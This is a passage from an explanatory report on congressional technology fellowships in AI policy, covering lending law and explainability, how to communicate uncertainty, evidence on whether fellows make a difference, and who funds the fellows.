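Wagstaff's review found almost no federal regulation written specifically for AI, a finding that is easy to misreport as "AI is unregulated". Booth calls that a common misconception, because many older laws apply whatever technology a company uses. Her example is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which requires lenders to explain why they denied someone credit. She concludes that the Act "effectively precludes" decision-support systems based on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, because it is hard to trace how these systems reach their results.

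The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons for the decision. It doesn't mention any technology, though a staffer could easily summarize it as "federal law bans deep learning in lending". Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and its official commentary says these must be factors the lender actually used. The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough. This means a lender that uses AI must be able to give the reasons for a rejection, but it doesn't have to explain the inner workings of the model.

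The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the Act for many lenders, applied this to AI in a 2022 circular. Lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau added that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation's accuracy, which may be impossible for some models. The bureau can withdraw guidance like this quickly, as it did with 67 documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B.

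> "A lender can use AI to decide on loans, but it has to give the people it turns down specific, accurate reasons. If it can't work out the reasons, it can't use that system."

Booth may be right in practice about systems whose reasons nobody can verify. But "effectively precludes" overstates the law, and a bank's lawyer would probably correct a senator who repeated it. Her point about supervision is easier to act on. She says two of the seven federal financial regulators, including the one that oversees mortgages, lack the power to examine and regulate the technology companies that financial institutions rely on. Congress could give them that power.

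### Words, numbers and trust

Readers can misinterpret words like "likely" even when the writer chooses them carefully. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, gives such words fixed meanings. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries to estimate the probabilities that sentences from the panel's reports were meant to convey. Their answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they read "very likely" as less probable than the scientists meant and "very unlikely" as more probable. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the researchers put the numerical range next to the word.

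Telling people that a figure was uncertain only slightly reduced their trust in the figure and its source in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports that some participants read a figure on its own, while others read it with a numerical range or a statement in words that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, and trust fell mostly when it was expressed in words. These results may reassure an office that worries admitting uncertainty will make the member look weak.

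The participants were members of the public reading about subjects such as migration and global warming, so legislators may react differently to a briefing on AI. The experiments also dealt with uncertainty about facts, and a forecast of when AI will replace researchers is much less certain than a migration estimate. Still, the results give a fellow little reason to remove a range from a memo to protect the senator's credibility, and some reason to state the range instead of writing "there is considerable uncertainty."

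## Does having technologists inside Congress improve its decisions, and whose views do they bring?

A fellow can explain AI accurately without improving Congress's decisions. Good decisions are hard to measure, so the programmes tend to count people. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* reports that 35 of its 130 fellows had moved into full-time congressional jobs by December 2025. One of the five newest staffers handles export controls on emerging technology for the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

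Retention matters because most fellows leave within a year or two and take what they have learned with them. But it is weak evidence of how much fellows help, because it depends heavily on office budgets. Moore, TechCongress' founder, said in 2023 that two-thirds of fellows wanted to stay and just under a third could. An office may also keep a fellow for writing good memos quickly, regardless of what the fellow knows about AI. Hosts' satisfaction isn't much better evidence, since an office has little reason to complain about free help. Shorr interviewed supervisors for his 2018 study, but he did not set out to judge fellows' performance.

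A fair test would compare offices that had a fellow with similar offices that didn't. There are probably enough offices for this, since many that want a fellow don't get one. But fellows and offices choose each other, so an office that attracts an AI fellow probably cared about AI already. A programme could avoid this problem by using a lottery to assign fellows, though both fellows and offices would dislike that.

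### A randomised trial with outside researchers

The closest experiment used visiting researchers instead of fellows. Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, published in 2021, tested a programme called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration on 96 congressional offices. The subject was child and family policy. The researchers randomly chose which offices would get the programme, which worked like this:

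1. A member of the programme's staff asked the office about its goals and what evidence it needed.
2. The programme matched the office with researchers who knew the subject and had learned how to work with Congress without lobbying.
3. The researchers met the office's staff, and could then write fact sheets, give briefings or review the wording of a bill.

The other offices got only publicly available research material.

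In the six months after the programme began, the 96 offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, and 108 of them included language about research evidence. About 23% more offices in the programme than in the comparison group introduced at least one bill with such language. It is unclear from the paper whether this is a relative difference or a gap in percentage points. If the groups were about the same size, the difference is between six and eleven offices. The programme did not make offices more likely to introduce any bill on children and families.

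Staffers in the programme also valued research 7% more as a way to understand issues, which is close to what people mean when they tell fellows to translate. They did not place more value on it for directly shaping policy, or for defending or attacking proposals.

The researchers counted a bill as using research if it referred to research, summarised findings or called for a new study, but they did not measure whether the bills were any better. A bill that quoted the one favourable study out of ten would count, and so would a bill that put off a decision by ordering more research. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, 2023) reports that federal behavioural health bills citing scientific evidence were over three times more likely to become law. But experienced sponsors with good staff may both cite more research and pass more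 bills, and a bill's passage does not show that it is good.

In the trial, contact with experts changed what offices wrote, even in a divided Congress, which is encouraging for fellowships. A fellow could have a larger effect because they are there every day. But the visiting researchers could draw on decades of studies of children and families, while a fellow working on AI often has only test results that will be out of date within months. The trial's measure, a count of bills citing research, would also miss some of a fellow's best work. One of Shorr's fellows, for example, persuaded other offices to drop misguided technology proposals.

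### Who pays for the fellows?

Even if fellows change what Congress writes, people disagree about whose views they bring. In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first class. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has long worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for the three senators closest to the majority leader's plans for AI legislation. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to need a licence to work on advanced AI.

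Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that this network would draw Congress away from problems AI already causes, such as bias and loss of privacy. She also thought licences would protect the biggest companies from competition. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows shouldn't draft laws or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic, replied that any returns would go to his philanthropic work.

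According to Fortune (2023), such funding is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said there that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. The first class may therefore have leaned towards the funder's concerns even if nobody screened applicants for their beliefs.

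Another safeguard, which Zwetsloot described in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), is that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes from the fellowship. This rules out the crudest kind of influence, but Horizon could still accept money from a donor who expects that people who know a lot about AI will come to share the donor's worries.

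Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35% of the money for AAAS's AI cohort, according to *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023). The idea for the cohort came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. He pitched it to the head of AAAS over dinner in July 2023, then asked friends who ran technology companies to contribute. AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows worked. Stretton compared the arrangement to big banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee, where one of the six fellows, Booth, worked.

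TechCongress also started with money from a technology entrepreneur, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but Moore told Bordelon that it had stopped taking corporate funding. It avoids fellowships focused on a single technology and is wary of applicants who only want to work on AI.

### Did the money change anything?

The funding and placements are well documented, but there is much less evidence that they changed any office's position. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on licensing. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said that he made the decisions and that senior aides supervised the fellow. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on policy under the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds chip manufacturing and research. Offices have reason to play down a fellow's influence, so these replies are weak evidence too.

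Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, which also weakens the theory that the fellows were serving AI companies. The network also didn't keep the control that the headline suggested. A later Politico report, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, described a campaign led by IBM and Meta that had already persuaded key lawmakers to tone down their warnings about AI.

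The evidence from the AAAS fellows' work is also mixed. Wagstaff's AI literacy bill places no requirements on the companies that helped pay for the cohort, but those companies gain nothing from Booth's strict reading of lending law or her concern about gaps in supervision. Two fellows out of six are too few to support a conclusion about the cohort.

By 2025, criticism of Horizon focused on export controls on advanced chips, a policy supported by many people who worry about AI catastrophe. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced a bill to put American buyers ahead of foreign ones for top chips. His office didn't say whether the fellow had worked on it. National security hawks also support export controls,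 so Banks may well have wanted the bill anyway and taken on a fellow who could help. Horizon said that host organisations decide what fellows work on, and a source close to it told the Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of export controls.

Disclosure would help in all these cases, whoever is right about influence. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure of where fellows come from. In *Professionalizing & Enriching the Congressional Internship and Fellowship Experience*, Moore (2021) had already asked Congress for a public register of every fellow paid from outside, listing the original source of the money, any organisation it passed through, the amount and the host office. Moore also proposed that former fellows be required to wait a year before lobbying the office where they had served. A register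 would let a colleague or reporter who reads a fellow's memo check who paid for the fellow's time.

### Which technologists go into policy?

Even if no donor tried to influence anything, the fellows could still share a bias because they all chose to apply. Chilson, the former Federal Trade Commission technologist, told the Horizon Institute for Public Service that engineers used to give up a lot by moving into policy, so the pessimists about technology's effects on society went to Washington while those who were optimistic or neutral stayed in industry.

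The argument makes sense, but Chilson gives no figures for it. Pessimists can also disagree with each other. Raji and Open Philanthropy both worry about AI, but Raji sees Open Philanthropy's focus as a distraction. Some evidence suggests that fellows are unusual people. Moore reported 865 applications to TechCongress in one year, some from people willing to take six-figure pay cuts. Applicants could have been motivated by worry about technology, curiosity or an interest in public service. A fellowship may also weaken the effect Chilson describes, since an optimist can try policy for a year and then go back to industry.

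Chilson also argues that engineers expect laws to work like code, which runs as written without anyone having to interpret it. His interviewer, Zwetsloot, gave an example. An engineer or scientist at OpenAI once asked Zwetsloot why policy people made everything so complicated, and suggested that the US and China could sign a contract requiring either country to pay $5 billion if one of its autonomous weapons sank an aircraft carrier by mistake.

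Chilson's main example is net neutrality, the principle that internet providers shouldn't control what their customers can view. It began as an academic idea with broad support and ended in a fight over regulating internet service under rules written for telephones. This is a good example of a policy growing far beyond its original purpose, but weaker evidence that engineers misunderstand law. The Federal Communications Commission adopted the telephone rules in 2015, after a court had struck down most of its earlier attempt, and lawyers played a large part in that decision. Chilson thinks support from a programme like Horizon reduces the problem, although he said so in a conversation with its director.

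The shortage of technologists seems to be worse among conservatives. Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, told Transformer that there was too little technical talent in general, "but especially on the right". Chilson agrees, and says this is because people who trust markets tend to build companies and because the left has invested more in training technology policy specialists at universities.

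The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, so Republican offices aren't going without fellows. But a fellow in a Republican office may not be a Republican, and the count doesn't include permanent staff. Hammond's organisation runs a fellowship to train conservative staffers in AI policy, so he has a stake in the problem as well as first-hand knowledge of it.

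### Advocate or honest broker?

Fellows bring their own opinions and have to decide what to do with them. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes an issue advocate, who tries to narrow the choices, often to one, from an honest broker, who clarifies or widens them and leaves the decision to someone else. He compares the honest broker to a travel website, which lists a customer's options without recommending any.

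An honest broker advising a senator on the security of model weights might offer four options: leave it to the companies, send them a letter, ask for a voluntary standard, or require one by law. An issue advocate would argue for one of the four. Pielke considers open advocacy essential to democracy, but he objects to stealth advocacy, in which an expert hides a preference behind the science, for instance by telling the senator that the technical facts leave only one option.

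A fellow who works for a partisan member can't be an honest broker for Congress as a whole, because the member already has positions and the fellow writes speeches and questions to promote them. But before the member decides, the fellow can set out all four options fairly, including the ones the fellow dislikes. After that, the fellow is openly helping an elected politician argue for a choice. Pielke thinks any individual will find honest brokering very difficult, because everyone has biases and incomplete knowledge. He prefers to leave it to committees of experts.

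He also warns that experts who call themselves science communicators without thinking about which role they are playing easily become stealth advocates. Fellows who call themselves translators run the same risk, because someone has to choose which facts to translate. A fellow who briefs a senator every month on stolen model weights but never on biased lending software influences the senator's priorities, even if every sentence is accurate.

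In *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, Dotson (2022) offers a role that suits a member's office better, that of the thoughtful partisan. He takes the idea from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought all analysis serves some group's interests. A thoughtful partisan admits this, doesn't distort the evidence and looks for solutions that opponents can accept. Dotson's example is a Massachusetts institute that helps companies find affordable replacements for toxic chemicals, so they have less reason to fight or evade the rules. A fellow could do something similar by finding out which parts of a security standard a Republican co-sponsor would accept. The fellow would still need technical knowledge to avoid conceding the part that makes the standard work.

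### Where else could Congress get advice?

Moore started TechCongress because of a 2013 vote on a bill about sharing cyber threat information. He was working for Representative Henry Waxman and needed to know what it meant to make personal data anonymous. He found nobody in Congress who could help, so he asked a technology company's lobbyist. A fellow supported by a funder may therefore be taking the place of a lobbyist who has a much more direct interest in the answer.

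Companies have made this kind of help easy to get. According to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, 460 organisations lobbied on AI in 2023, nearly three times as many as the year before, and their lobbyists briefed lawmakers and staffers with slides and papers. Company experts often know the technology better than any fellow, so staffers should listen to them despite the conflict of interest.

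Universities offer a broader view. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists fifteen sessions for congressional staffers over three days in August, on subjects from chips and data to national security and law. Raji was one of the speakers on governance. The dinner speakers included Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the closing conversation featured John Hennessy, chair of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Some of the academics have companies too, including Fei-Fei Li, the institute's founding director, who runs an AI firm.

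With so many speakers, no single interest controls what staffers hear, and the published programme lists the speakers and many of their business ties. But three days of talks in August won't help a staffer who has to judge an amendment overnight in March. A fellow can read the amendment that night, and may remember what a lobbyist told the office about it a month earlier.

A permanent employee could do the same without an outside funder or a one-year limit. Kosar told Transformer that privately funded fellowships do good, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government, but asked why Congress relies on them when it "can just hire it itself". The fellowships' defenders largely agree. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that government needs this expertise permanently on staff, and an aide to Senator Ron Wyden, whose office hosted an AAAS fellow, said that more money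 for staff would reduce the need for fellowships. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that a modern version of the Office of Technology Assessment would cost close to $100 million a year, about four times Meta's lobbying budget for 2025.
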